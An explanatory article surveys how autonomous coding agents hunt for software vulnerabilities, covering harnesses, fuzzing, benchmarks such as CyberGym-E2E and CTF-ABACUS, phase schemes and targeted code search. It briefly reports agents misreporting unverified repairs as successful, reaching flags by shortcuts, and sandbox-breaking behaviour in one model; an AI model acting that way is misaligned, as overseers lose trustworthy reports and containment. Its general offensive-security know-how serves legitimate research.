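# How autonomous coding agents search a codebase for security flaws

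## What a coding agent does when it looks for a security flaw

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. Programmers use these agents to write and repair software, and security researchers use them to search existing code for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended. The agent usually surveys the project first, then narrows its search to a few suspicious places. It then tests whether a suspected flaw is real, and sometimes builds a working attack.

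Attempts to automate the search for security flaws are older than language models. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a contest for systems that could find, demonstrate and patch flaws by themselves. A second DARPA contest, AIxCC, began when language models were still weak, and its entrants at first relied mostly on older techniques. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) recount in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that by the finals in August 2025, the finalists' systems relied much more on AI, and that they found 18 previously unknown flaws in open-source software already in production.

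### The loop and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The software around it, called the harness, provides tools, instructions, some form of memory, and limits on time and money. The harness first sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request, such as listing the contents of a directory. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the conversation, which the model uses to choose its next step. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops it at a limit. Each attempt at a task is called a run, and the ordered record of its actions and results is called its trajectory.

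*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a successful run, on the image-processing program GraphicsMagick. The agent browsed the project, searched for the function that reads a particular image format, read the code around it and wrote a small malformed image to test its suspicion. Within 23 steps it had an image that triggered the flaw. It then revised its fix until all the checks passed.

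Unlike earlier machine learning systems for security, a coding agent can use feedback. The older systems that Bajaj and colleagues describe only labeled a function or a line as probably vulnerable. When an agent's test input fails to crash the program, the agent can go back to the code, find the check that rejected the input, and try again.

The harness can greatly affect how many tasks an agent completes. Shi and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two harnesses, and it completed about twice as many tasks in Claude Code as in OpenHands. They attribute the difference largely to how the agents read code. OpenHands tended to load entire files, while Claude Code searched for a pattern and read only the lines around each match. Claude Code also kept a to-do list, which reduced repeated reading. Some harnesses intervene more directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude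 Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the harness inserted a message telling the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. A published success rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, harness and budget.

### Why the agent cannot read everything

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure this window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The instructions, file contents, command output and the model's own earlier reasoning all take up space in it.

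Real projects are far too big for an agent to read in full. Across the 920 tasks that Shi and colleagues assembled, the median project has 1,811 files and 613,227 lines of code, and the largest has almost 7.5 million lines. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million. At roughly ten tokens per line, the median project is about six million tokens long, while the models in that study could hold about a million at most. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading the median project once would cost close to $50, before the agent had tested anything. Shi and colleagues allowed $10 for a whole run in their main comparison.

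The flaw itself is usually small. In the same set of tasks, the median fix by the projects' own developers changed seven lines in one file.

The agent has to choose what to read, usually with search commands such as grep, which prints every line that matches a pattern. It is unlikely to find a flaw in a file it never opens, but if it reads too much, it runs out of space in its context window. Shi and colleagues saw this in failed runs, where large files and long command outputs had filled the window. Some harnesses summarize older parts of the conversation to free up space, but this loses details that may matter later.

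A much larger context window would ease the problem but not remove it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, cites Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behavior. Freedom from exploitable states is such a property. Even an agent that could fit all the code in its window would have no general procedure for determining by reading whether the code has exploitable states, and would still have to form specific suspicions and test them.

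### Bugs, vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and exploits

People use these four words loosely, but the differences between them matter to much of the evidence on agents. A flaw that Bajaj and colleagues found with an agent in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, illustrates these differences. According to a comment in the code, the program should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough. The comparison below the comment was reversed, so the program reused the block when it was too small. Apple shipped the mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026.

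The faulty comparison was a bug, a word that covers any error in a program, including a misspelled menu item. It was also a vulnerability, because a program with no special privileges could reach it and make the kernel write beyond the memory set aside for the data. A suspected vulnerability is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

A proof of concept is an input or small program that triggers the flaw, showing that it exists. It doesn't have to be useful to an attacker, and often it only crashes the target. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as access to secret data or control of the machine.

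An agent that can trigger a memory error in a program may still be far from controlling it. Anthropic grades some of its tests on a five-step scale that runs from a memory error to control over which instructions the program executes next. In one of these tests, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 reached at least the first step in 78.7% of trials but reached the top step on only 17 of roughly 830 targets. A claim that an agent "broke" a program could therefore refer to either end of the scale.

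Exploits are also useful for defense. CSET notes that a developer can run an exploit against a repaired program to test the repair. If the exploit fails, that is some evidence that the repair works, though another route to the same flaw may remain open.

### Fuzzing, sanitizers and oracles

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Many fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reached new code. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for open-source projects, and by May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Fuzzing needs an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the generated data to the part of the program under test, and it works poorly on flaws that appear only after elaborate setup. Bajaj and colleagues think a fuzzer would have been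 unlikely to find the XNU flaw easily for that reason, although a person who knew what to look for would spot it at once.

Agents are an alternative to fuzzers, but they can also use them. An agent can write the entry point, start the fuzzer and sort through the crashes, which used to take an expert.

A sanitizer is a tool built into a program to report memory errors as they happen. It is needed because a program written in a language such as C or C++ can write past the end of its memory and often keep running with no visible error. AddressSanitizer, one of the most common sanitizers, adds checks when a developer compiles the program. When a check fails, the program stops and prints a report that gives the type of error and its place in the code.

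In software testing, an oracle is an automatic check for whether a flaw was triggered or a task solved. A sanitizer makes a good oracle because it either produces a report or does not. Evaluators want such a check because an agent's own account is unreliable. Shi and colleagues found that in failed runs, some agents claimed a successful repair without having verified it, and others emphasized the steps that had worked and played down those that had not.

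Every oracle misses some kinds of flaw. One that detects only memory errors would miss a serious vulnerability in a web shop that shows one customer another customer's invoices. Shi and colleagues list logic flaws, injection flaws (where a program mistakes a user's data for commands), timing errors between parallel processes, and web security problems among the types that need some other kind of check. Their own tasks cover only memory errors in C and C++, which are easy to score automatically, and other large benchmarks based on the OSS-Fuzz archive are also weighted toward memory errors.

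### The kinds of evaluation task

Evaluations differ mainly in how much of the work the evaluator has already done before the agent starts.

| Kind of task | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | A puzzle built for the purpose | Recovering a hidden string, the flag |
| Reproducing a known flaw | The code and a written description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
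| End-to-end discovery | The code and the means to build and run it | A triggering input, and a repair that stops the crash and passes the project's tests |
| Exploit building | A known flaw, often with an input that triggers it | A demonstrated gain, such as reading a protected secret |
| Search for unknown flaws | Real software with all known repairs in place | A new flaw, confirmed by an oracle or by the software's maintainers |

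The earlier benchmarks for agents relied on capture-the-flag tasks, which come from human hacking competitions and are easy to score. But the designer of each task has planted a weakness and made sure that a route to the flag exists, so the agent starts with the information that there is something to find.

Reproduction tasks give an agent a description of a real past flaw in real software and ask it to reproduce the flaw. The best known set, CyberGym, has about 1,500 of these tasks from 188 projects. The agent can skip most of the search because the description may name the function or the type of error. Anthropic no longer includes CyberGym in its reports because strong models now score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

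In end-to-end tasks, the agent receives no description of the flaw. In those that Shi and colleagues built, it must find a flaw, write an input that triggers the sanitizer, and repair the code. The researchers also check whether the repair stops the crash they had in mind, but this does not affect the score, because large projects often contain several flaws and fixing a different one still counts as success. They also run a patch-only version, in which the agent receives the triggering input and the crash report and only has to repair the code. Comparing the two versions helps them determine whether an agent has trouble finding flaws or repairing them.

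Exploit-building tasks start after a flaw has been found. ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has 869 such tasks, drawn from open-source programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and succeeds if it reads a secret stored outside the area it has permission to use. As in capture-the-flag exercises, an agent may reach the secret through some other weakness, so a model reviews each success to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. In the version that Anthropic reports, the reviewer is the same model that is being tested, which is a reason for some caution about the number of successes.

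In another exploit-building test, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the agent has more choice. It receives 50 categories of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and must work out which are exploitable.

Searching for unknown flaws is the task closest to what a security researcher does. In one such test, Anthropic gives the model an entry point into a fully patched open-source program and no hint about where to look. In a less constrained setting outside the laboratory, Bajaj and colleagues report around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel from their work with language models. More than 20 of these so far have a number in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Because nobody knows how many flaws the kernel still contains, researchers can count the flaws the agents found but can't tell what share they missed.

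In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on their own. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in the company's own test. The British government's AI Security Institute tested attacks on simulated networks rather than code search. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), says that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke through the hardest network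 in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately included a way in.

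## How researchers divide a run into phases

A success rate doesn't show the work that led to a run's outcome. The trajectory records that work, but nobody can read trajectories in bulk. Theori, the security company that built one AIxCC system, reports in *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) that the logs from the system's test runs came to more than a hundred gigabytes.

Researchers group the steps of a run into phases so they can measure how much effort goes into each one and find where failed runs go wrong. They have no common list of phases, partly because they study different kinds of task and partly because some lists are plans for an agent to follow, while others describe what agents did.

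### Three schemes

Bajaj and colleagues describe a workflow with five phases. In reconnaissance, the agent identifies the program's entry points, its main components and the outside libraries it uses. In vulnerability scoping, the agent narrows its search to certain kinds of flaw in certain parts of the program. If the program accepts data from users, for example, the agent may concentrate on the code that parses that data. During hypothesis creation, the agent names specific suspected flaws, sometimes with help from a fuzzer or another analysis tool, and may write inputs meant to reach the suspect code. In hypothesis verification, it runs those inputs against the program or has another agent review the suspected flaw. If the flaw isn't confirmed, the agent either drops it or gathers more evidence and tries again. The last phase, downstream applications, includes any work that follows confirmation,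 such as reporting the flaw to the maintainers or repairing it.

The researchers developed this workflow as a plan while searching kernels, firmware, drivers and web applications, not by labeling recorded steps. People can do parts of it. For XNU, the researchers did much of the scoping themselves by prompting the agent with combinations of a module and a class of bug. The order can also vary. In one Linux case, a fuzzer crashed the kernel before anyone had an explanation. The agent then read the crash report, guessed that two threads were interfering with each other, and wrote a program to test the guess. The agent failed many times but finished within several hours.

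Shi and colleagues started from trajectories instead. They sampled 200 at random, all from Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and found five phases in a typical successful run. The agent extracts keywords, such as function names and file paths, from a description of the vulnerability. It searches for the relevant code, then analyzes it to learn what would trigger the flaw. It writes a first proof of concept, then revises it using feedback from the validation script. Compared with the workflow of Bajaj and colleagues, this list gives more detail on how an agent tests a suspicion and less on how it decides where to look. It also stops at the proof of concept, although the task then requires a repair.

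The opening phase does not fit the benchmark, because the end-to-end tasks supply no description of the flaw and the patch-only tasks supply a crash report and a triggering input instead. The original CyberGym does give the agent a description, so the phase may have been carried over from it. In an end-to-end task, the agent's instructions are to start at the fuzzing entry point, work out how input bytes reach the rest of the code, trace the code, write and test a proof of concept, and repair the flaw, in that order. Some of the regularity in the sampled runs could therefore come from the prompt, and the sample can't show what order the agent would have chosen without it.

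Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, took their phases from a guide for human professionals, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers put five of the standard's phases in order:

1. Pre-engagement, in which the tester and the owner agree on the terms
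2. Intelligence gathering, which is reconnaissance
3. Vulnerability analysis
4. Exploitation
5. Post-exploitation, or what the attacker does after getting in

The standard also has a reporting phase. The researchers built a tool, CTF-ABACUS, that assigns a phase to every step of a run, and applied it to capture-the-flag tasks. Their list has no separate phase for verification, so testing a suspected flaw must count as either vulnerability analysis or exploitation.

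Penetration-testing phases suit attacks on live systems better than searches of source code. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on company networks into similar phases: reconnaissance, web exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. Reconnaissance there means finding exposed services from the outside, and post-exploitation includes moving from one computer to the next. An agent searching a codebase can read the program directly, and its work often ends with a proof of concept and a repair.

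### One run under three schemes

The GraphicsMagick run, in which the agent needed 23 steps to trigger a flaw, shows how the lists of phases correspond. The agent browsed the project during reconnaissance, then began targeted search when it used grep to find the function that reads files in MNG, an animated relative of the PNG image format.

The agent formed its hypothesis by following the code path through several source files. It suspected a heap buffer overflow, an error in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory it requested while running. Testing the malformed image was the verification phase, and the repair followed.

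| What the agent did | Bajaj and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Milner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsed the project | Reconnaissance | No matching phase | Intelligence gathering |
| Searched for the image-reading function | Vulnerability scoping | Targeted search | Vulnerability analysis |
| Followed the code path through several files | Hypothesis creation | Code analysis | Vulnerability analysis |
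| Wrote an image that triggered the flaw | Hypothesis creation, then verification | Writing and revising a proof of concept | Exploitation |
| Repaired the code | Downstream applications | No matching phase | No matching phase |

The last column is approximate because Milner and colleagues labeled puzzles, not this run. The fourth row is the most debatable. A labeler who followed the penetration-testing standard would probably label the malformed image as exploitation, even though a crash alone doesn't give an attacker control of the machine. A large share of the steps labeled "exploitation" in one study can therefore be the same kind of work as steps labeled "verification" in another.

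### Two meanings of verification

In most work on finding unknown flaws, verification comes late and means testing a hypothesis. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the effort an agent spends to determine whether a suspected flaw can be triggered. The agent may trace data through the code, run the program or build a proof of concept, and verification ends when it confirms the flaw or gives up on it. The research newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (Berkeley RDI, 2026) uses the word similarly when it condenses Shi and colleagues' benchmark into three stages: discover, verify and patch.

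Other researchers use the word for a check near the start. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, divide penetration tests into five phases, two of which have verification in their names:

1. Target discovery
2. Attack-surface verification
3. Precondition establishment
4. Exploit triggering
5. Result verification

The researchers gave their agents the address of a running service, the catalog number of a known flaw and a goal, such as reading a particular file, but no source code. Attack-surface verification meant confirming that the service, page or interface affected by the flaw was there. Result verification meant checking that the agent had obtained the evidence the task required. Neither phase tests whether an unknown flaw exists, since the researchers had already named the flaw.

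One of their failed runs shows why the early check matters. The agent was given a task involving a flaw in Zabbix, a program for monitoring computer networks, but attributed the flaw to phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases. It kept looking for phpMyAdmin pages on a server running something else, and failed before constructing an attack.

*OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that reads source code and uses targeted search during verification. Before verification, the system examines units of code and attaches provisional findings to some of them. The model then acts as a remote attacker with only a web browser and no administrator password, and tries to work out an attack on each of those units. It searches the codebase, reads functions and traces calls to find more code that helps it judge the provisional finding. It must try several approaches before it concludes that there is no vulnerability.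 Dynamic testing, which runs the program, is a separate part of the system.

*Co-RedTeam* (2026) also has an early check of this kind. One agent drafts a suspected flaw and its evidence: where outside input enters, which dangerous operation it reaches, and the conditions that make an attack possible. A second agent reviews the draft by reading, and can open the code or consult vulnerability documentation. The system tries to exploit the flaw by running code only after this review. The paper calls the reviewer an "independent verifier", but drafts that pass are still hypotheses.

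The disagreement about order is therefore mostly about what "verified" means. An early check, done by reading the code, lets the agent discard bad guesses before putting much work into them. The later test has to establish that the flaw is real, and running the program usually gives the strongest evidence. Bajaj and colleagues allow both methods within a single phase, so even when an agent is said to have "verified" a flaw under their workflow, the reader still has to check which method it used.

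### How CTF-ABACUS labels a step

Milner and colleagues collected 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag puzzles from four benchmarks. All attempts used the D-CIPHER harness, in which a planning agent delegates work to other agents. The researchers first merged the agents' records into one sequence, inserting delegated work at the point where the planner assigned it. They count each use of a tool, together with its output, as one step, but leave out operations that only pass control between agents. The model's written reasoning is not counted as a step, but they consult it to find out where a flag came from.

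Each step gets two labels, a phase and a technique. The techniques come from published catalogs of security methods and weaknesses, with different catalogs for web puzzles, cryptography and other categories. If a step matches nothing in the catalogs, the tool proposes a new technique, and a person checks it before it is added to the list.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, assigned the labels separately, which produced 2,870 profiles. The researchers showed them only the action and its output, and used models from two companies so that a judge's possible preference for models from its own family would not decide the results.

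A simpler method is to match commands against fixed rules. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) does this for agents that repair ordinary software bugs. Its rules sort steps into locating code, patching it, validating the patch and a few other categories. They also record the outcome of each step, so an edit that produces a syntax error gets a different label from a clean edit, and a failed test gets a different label from a passed one. Such rules take little computation and give the same result every time. They suit repair work, where commands for editing and testing are easy to recognize. In a security puzzle, however, the same command can be part of an honest analysis or can simply print an exposed flag, and only the surrounding steps show which it was.

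Milner and colleagues checked their labels in two ways, one of which was an automated audit. It compared each reconstructed run with its trajectory and scored how well the phases, techniques and flag events fitted the evidence. The average score was 98.3 out of 100. The researchers call this audit "family-matched", which suggests that the auditing model came from the same family as the judge. If so, the two could make the same mistakes.

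Security researchers also re-judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its findings that an agent had genuinely solved a puzzle, and with 86.7% of its findings that a flag had appeared without a demonstrated exploit. These figures measure agreement on whole runs, so they only indirectly support the phase assigned to each step, which the counts of effort depend on.

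Human labelers don't always agree on phases. Yu and colleagues had two people independently decide in which phase each of 60 failed runs had broken down. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is generally considered good. In difficult cases, the labelers' rule was to choose the phase where the problem began and ignore its later consequences. For example, if an agent picked the wrong page and then sent it repeated failed attacks, the failure belonged to attack-surface verification.

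### Where the steps go

More than half of all steps in the puzzles went to reconnaissance.

| Phase | Share of steps | Distinct techniques | Most common technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 52% | 71 | Probing a running service (27%) |
| Vulnerability analysis | 19% | 126 | Depends on the category of puzzle (at most 18%) |
| Exploitation | 15% | 66 | Writing a script that solves the puzzle (40%) |
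| Post-exploitation | Under 2% | 12 | Reading the captured flag (80%) |

These shares add up to between 86% and 88%. Milner and colleagues do not break down the remaining 12% to 14%. Their scheme also includes pre-engagement and reporting, which presumably account for the rest, perhaps along with steps that fit no phase.

Vulnerability analysis has the most varied techniques, because an agent examines a web application very differently from an encrypted message. Exploitation is more uniform, and outside web puzzles it mostly consists of writing and running a script. Post-exploitation is a small phase, partly because the agent has little reason to continue once it has the flag.

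The 52% is a share of steps, not of time or money, so a search that takes a second counts as much as a test that takes an hour. Zhang and colleagues measured time in 300 open-ended searches of real projects and found that verification took about three-quarters of it. They label each step as hypothesis formation, verification or other. When a step could be either of the first two, they count it as verification, which makes their figure an upper bound. They also count tracing data through the code as verification, while a judge in the other study could label the same work as vulnerability analysis.

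The two results are compatible, because an agent could take many quick steps to look around and then spend most of its time on a few slow tests. The puzzle figures are weak evidence for how an agent would divide its effort in a large codebase, because the most common reconnaissance technique in the puzzles was probing a running service, which an agent reading a library's source code may never need to do.

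### Measuring the path through the phases

Shares of steps leave out their order. Two agents could each spend half their steps on reconnaissance, one of them all at the beginning and the other in short returns throughout the run. To capture the difference, Milner and colleagues use monotonicity, the fraction of transitions between phases that lead to a later phase:

monotonicity = transitions to a later phase ÷ all transitions

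They call a path diagonal if its monotonicity is at least 0.8, zigzag if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and baseline if it is below 0.5. They describe baseline paths as having no net progress.

Suppose an agent takes eight steps, and the judge labels them with the numbers of the phases listed earlier: 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. The agent gathers information, begins to analyze a possible weakness, goes back for more information, resumes the analysis, exploits the flaw and reads the flag. The phase changes five times, four times to a later phase (2 to 3 twice, 3 to 4, and 4 to 5) and once to an earlier one (3 to 2). The monotonicity is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, just enough for a diagonal path.

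This calculation counts a transition only when the phase changes. The published definition is unclear about whether consecutive steps in the same phase also count. If they did, the example would have seven transitions and a monotonicity of 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57, which would make it a zigzag. The reported results suggest that only phase changes count. Runs with a genuine exploit have a monotonicity of 0.80, against 0.50 for runs that reached the flag by a shortcut. An agent that spends many consecutive steps in reconnaissance would be unlikely to reach 0.80 if every repeated step lowered its score.

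A run can have high monotonicity even if the agent doesn't get far. For example, an agent that moves once from reconnaissance to vulnerability analysis and then stops has a monotonicity of 1. Milner and colleagues therefore also report depth, which reflects how far through the phases the run gets.

Nor is a return to an earlier phase necessarily a mistake. If a test fails because the agent misunderstood the input format, going back to the code is the right response. Some researchers avoid ranking the phases at all. *Reveree* (2026) studies agents that work out how a program functions, a task known as reverse engineering, and sorts their actions into six states:

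- Triage, a first look at the file
- Static inspection of the code
- Dynamic inspection, in which the program runs
- Scripting
- Validation, which here means submitting the flag
- Other

A Markov chain then summarizes each run by giving the probability of moving from each of these states to any other, based only on the current state. The chain doesn't rank states as more or less advanced, so it can represent an agent that alternates between reading and running a program without treating half of its moves as setbacks.

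*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that learns the states from the records of coding agents. For one widely used agent, SWE-agent, the method reduced almost 60,000 states to 25. Two cycles stood out, one between searching for files and navigating within them, and the other between editing code and executing it. The tasks were ordinary programming, but the same loops appear in security work, where an agent reads code, tests an input and returns to the code with the result. A list of phases is a convenient summary of such a run, but it makes the run look more orderly than it was.

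### Whether the task or the model shapes the path

In the data from Milner and colleagues, the shape of the path depends more on the task than on the model. They measured this with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 when two classifications are unrelated to 1 when they are completely associated. Under the Claude and GPT judges, respectively, it was 0.08 and 0.10 between shape and model, 0.26 and 0.27 between shape and puzzle category, and 0.29 and 0.28 between shape and benchmark. The associations with category and benchmark were about three times as strong as the association with the model, but they were still modest and leave much of the variation between runs unexplained.

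Mehtiyev and Assunção seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary coding agents. They analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on 500 software repair tasks. Agents that gathered more context before editing and put more work into validation succeeded more often, and each agent tended to behave similarly across tasks. The model also influenced behavior more than the harness did.

The studies differ in how much their tasks and agents vary. Milner and colleagues compared puzzles as different as web attacks and cryptography, but ran every model in the same harness. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 8 harnesses and 14 models, but every task was to repair a bug in a Python project from a written report. The first study was therefore better able to detect the influence of the task, and the second the influence of the agent. Milner and colleagues also measured whether a path moves forward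 through ranked phases, while Mehtiyev and Assunção measured how much of a run goes to each kind of action. An agent could have a fixed habit of testing its work thoroughly and still follow a direct path on an easy puzzle and a winding one on a hard puzzle.

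## From reading the whole project to searching for one flaw

An agent searching a large project has to narrow thousands of files down to a few lines. It usually does this in stages, first choosing a part of the project, then a file or function, and finally the path that one piece of data takes through the code. Each stage reduces how much code the agent has to read, but can also exclude the code that contains the flaw.

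### What reconnaissance looks for

During reconnaissance, the agent mainly looks for the places where outside data enters the program. An attacker can usually influence a program only through the data it accepts, so an error that no outside data can reach is rarely a vulnerability. In an image library, the entry points are the functions that open image files, and in a web application they are the functions that answer requests from browsers. The agent also needs a rough idea of what the main components do, which it can often get from directory names, build scripts and documentation.

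Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, grade reconnaissance on five levels:

1. Listing the target's basic assets
2. Identifying the technologies and services in use
3. Mapping the interfaces and entry points
4. Explaining what each interface is for
5. Ranking the most likely and most damaging routes of attack

This scale covers security agents in general, including those that attack live systems, so an "asset" can be a server as well as a source file. For an agent that reads code, the step from a map to a ranking matters most, because a complete list of entry points in a big project may be too long to follow up, and the agent needs a way to choose where to start.

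Benchmarks often narrow the search in advance. The instructions in Shi and colleagues' end-to-end tasks direct the agent to the fuzzing entry point. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) name the entry point, add brief guidance on the input format, and explicitly exclude the choice of where to attack from their study. Results from such tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would choose among hundreds of entry points by itself.

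Reconnaissance looks different when the agent has only a compiled program and no source code. *Implicit Patterns in LLM-Based Binary Analysis* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows the start of one such session. The agent listed the program's 26 functions, read the code at its starting point, and printed the text stored in the file. Words such as "cmd" and "system" suggested that the program passed commands to the operating system. The agent looked up the function that did this and found three places that called it. Within about ten steps, it had moved from reconnaissance to a targeted search, reading backward from one of those calls to see where the command text came from.

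### Ranking files and giving each agent a different one

Anthropic used a simple form of ranking when it searched open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a project and its source code in a container with no internet access, starting Claude Code there, and giving it a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability.

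Before starting the search, the researchers asked the model to score each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would score 1, because nothing in it could be vulnerable. A file that parses raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might score 5. The researchers started agents on the highest-scoring files and worked down the list.

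They also asked each agent to focus on a different file. Many copies of one model, given the same project and request, are likely to notice the same obvious bug, and the researchers wanted to avoid finding it hundreds of times. Assigning different files spread the search across the project and let the agents work in parallel. The container held the whole project, so an agent could still open other files when the code led to them.

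The score reflects what a file does, which is only a rough guide to whether it contains a mistake. The budget may run out before an agent examines a low-scoring file that contains a flaw. The ranking may also work less well for flaws that arise only when two harmless files are combined, because neither file has to look suspicious on its own. Carlini and colleagues do not report a comparison without the ranking, so the ranking's effect on cost or on the number of flaws found is unknown.

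Even with a ranking, the search took many runs. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that handles network connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

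### Following one suspicion through the code

Targeted search uses many of the same commands as reconnaissance, but for a different purpose. Lu and Chen account for this when they label an agent's steps. They count a grep command as locating code if the agent is trying to find a file, and as reasoning about the vulnerability if it is checking a suspected flaw.

A typical search starts with a pattern, such as the name of a function that copies memory. The agent reads a short excerpt around each match and looks for anything that limits the size of the copy. If it finds no limit, it searches for calls to the function that contains the match, reads those excerpts, and keeps going until it reaches an entry point or finds a check that makes the copy safe. It can also start where outside data arrives and follow the data forward.

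Either way, the agent is trying to connect two places in the code. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) define both in *VulnGym*, their benchmark of published flaws. The entry point is code that someone outside the program can reach. The critical operation is where the vulnerability takes effect, such as an unsafe command or a missing permission check. The trace is the ordered series of steps between them. In one example, from the chat application Open WebUI, a prompt written by one user passes through several components before the program inserts it unsafely into a web page. Someone who read only the last step might not know that the text came from a user, and the code that accepts the prompt looks ordinary.

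Long traces are hard to recover. Ji and colleagues gave agents the vulnerable code and the title and description of the published advisory, and asked for the entry point, the critical operation and the path between them. An answer counted only if it came within five lines of both the entry point and the critical operation. Of the 31 traces with nine or more steps, the best of nine combinations of model and harness recovered 7. The agents could read and search files but not run the program, and the models were not the strongest available, so a current leading model with a full set of tools might do much better. An agent could also understand a flaw and still fail the strict scoring by naming a different line.

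Text search can lose track of a value when one function passes it to another, because the value often gets a new name and a search for the old name finds nothing. Some tools search by similarity instead. They turn each piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar pieces, and retrieve the nearest matches. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because two functions can share a dangerous value without resembling each other, and two nearly identical excerpts can differ in whether the program checked the value first. The paper describes codebadger, a tool that lets an agent ask how values and decisions in one part of a program affect another. An agent used it to trace a value through the image library libtiff and found a previously unreported buffer overflow, which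 a sanitizer confirmed.

Agents without such tools repeatedly open a file, read part of it and move to a related function. *Favia* (2026) documents this pattern in agents that decide whether a code change repairs a known vulnerability. After retrieving the vulnerability's description, the agents usually spent the next turn finding the relevant files, then alternated between reading excerpts and following calls. The description made their first search easier than it would be for an agent looking for an unknown flaw.

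Developers can also train a model to search in this way. The training examples for *Antares* (2026) include complete records of a model finding files from a written description, using only a terminal. These records make up 15% of the first-stage training data and teach the model to follow imports from file to file and to refine a search after seeing its results. A later stage rewards the model for locating vulnerabilities. *DREA* (2026) instead divides the work between two models. One forms hypotheses about flaws, and a smaller one on a local machine navigates the code, which uses many tokens but needs less expertise.

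### Whole files or short excerpts

Shi and colleagues attribute Claude Code's lead over OpenHands largely to the fact that it searches for patterns instead of loading whole files. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both harnesses on 615 tasks, limiting each run to $10 and 90 minutes.

| Result | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's input triggers a crash | 18.1% | 9.3% |
| Agent's repair also stops that crash | 12.1% | 7.2% |
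| Project's tests also pass, completing the task | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Patch-only version, with the crash supplied | 77.4% | 68.9% |

The completion rates correspond to about 65 tasks for Claude Code and 33 for OpenHands. In both harnesses, between 58% and 59% of the runs that triggered a crash went on to complete the task. Most of Claude Code's advantage therefore came before the repair, in finding a flaw and reaching it with an input, where better searching should help.

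The comparison still does not isolate the effect of reading style, because the harnesses differed in other ways. Claude Code used a to-do list, for example, and harnesses normally also differ in their instructions to the model and in how they handle a full context window. Claude Code also did better in the patch-only version, where the crash report includes the file and line, so some of its advantage probably had little to do with finding the right part of the project.

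The spending limit also makes the result harder to interpret, because whole files use more tokens and OpenHands could take fewer useful steps before its $10 ran out. In a separate analysis of budgets, Claude Code with the same model completed 5.5% of tasks with $2 per run, about what OpenHands achieved with $10. Shi and colleagues do not report results for OpenHands without a spending limit, so it is unclear whether reading whole files makes the agent worse at finding flaws or only makes the same search more expensive. A cleaner experiment would keep one harness and change only the tool for reading files.

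Other comparisons give no consistent ranking of harnesses. Ji and colleagues' results on their 31 hardest advisories show how much depends on the model:

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 found | 4 found | 4 found |
| OpenHands | 7 found | 2 found | 5 found |
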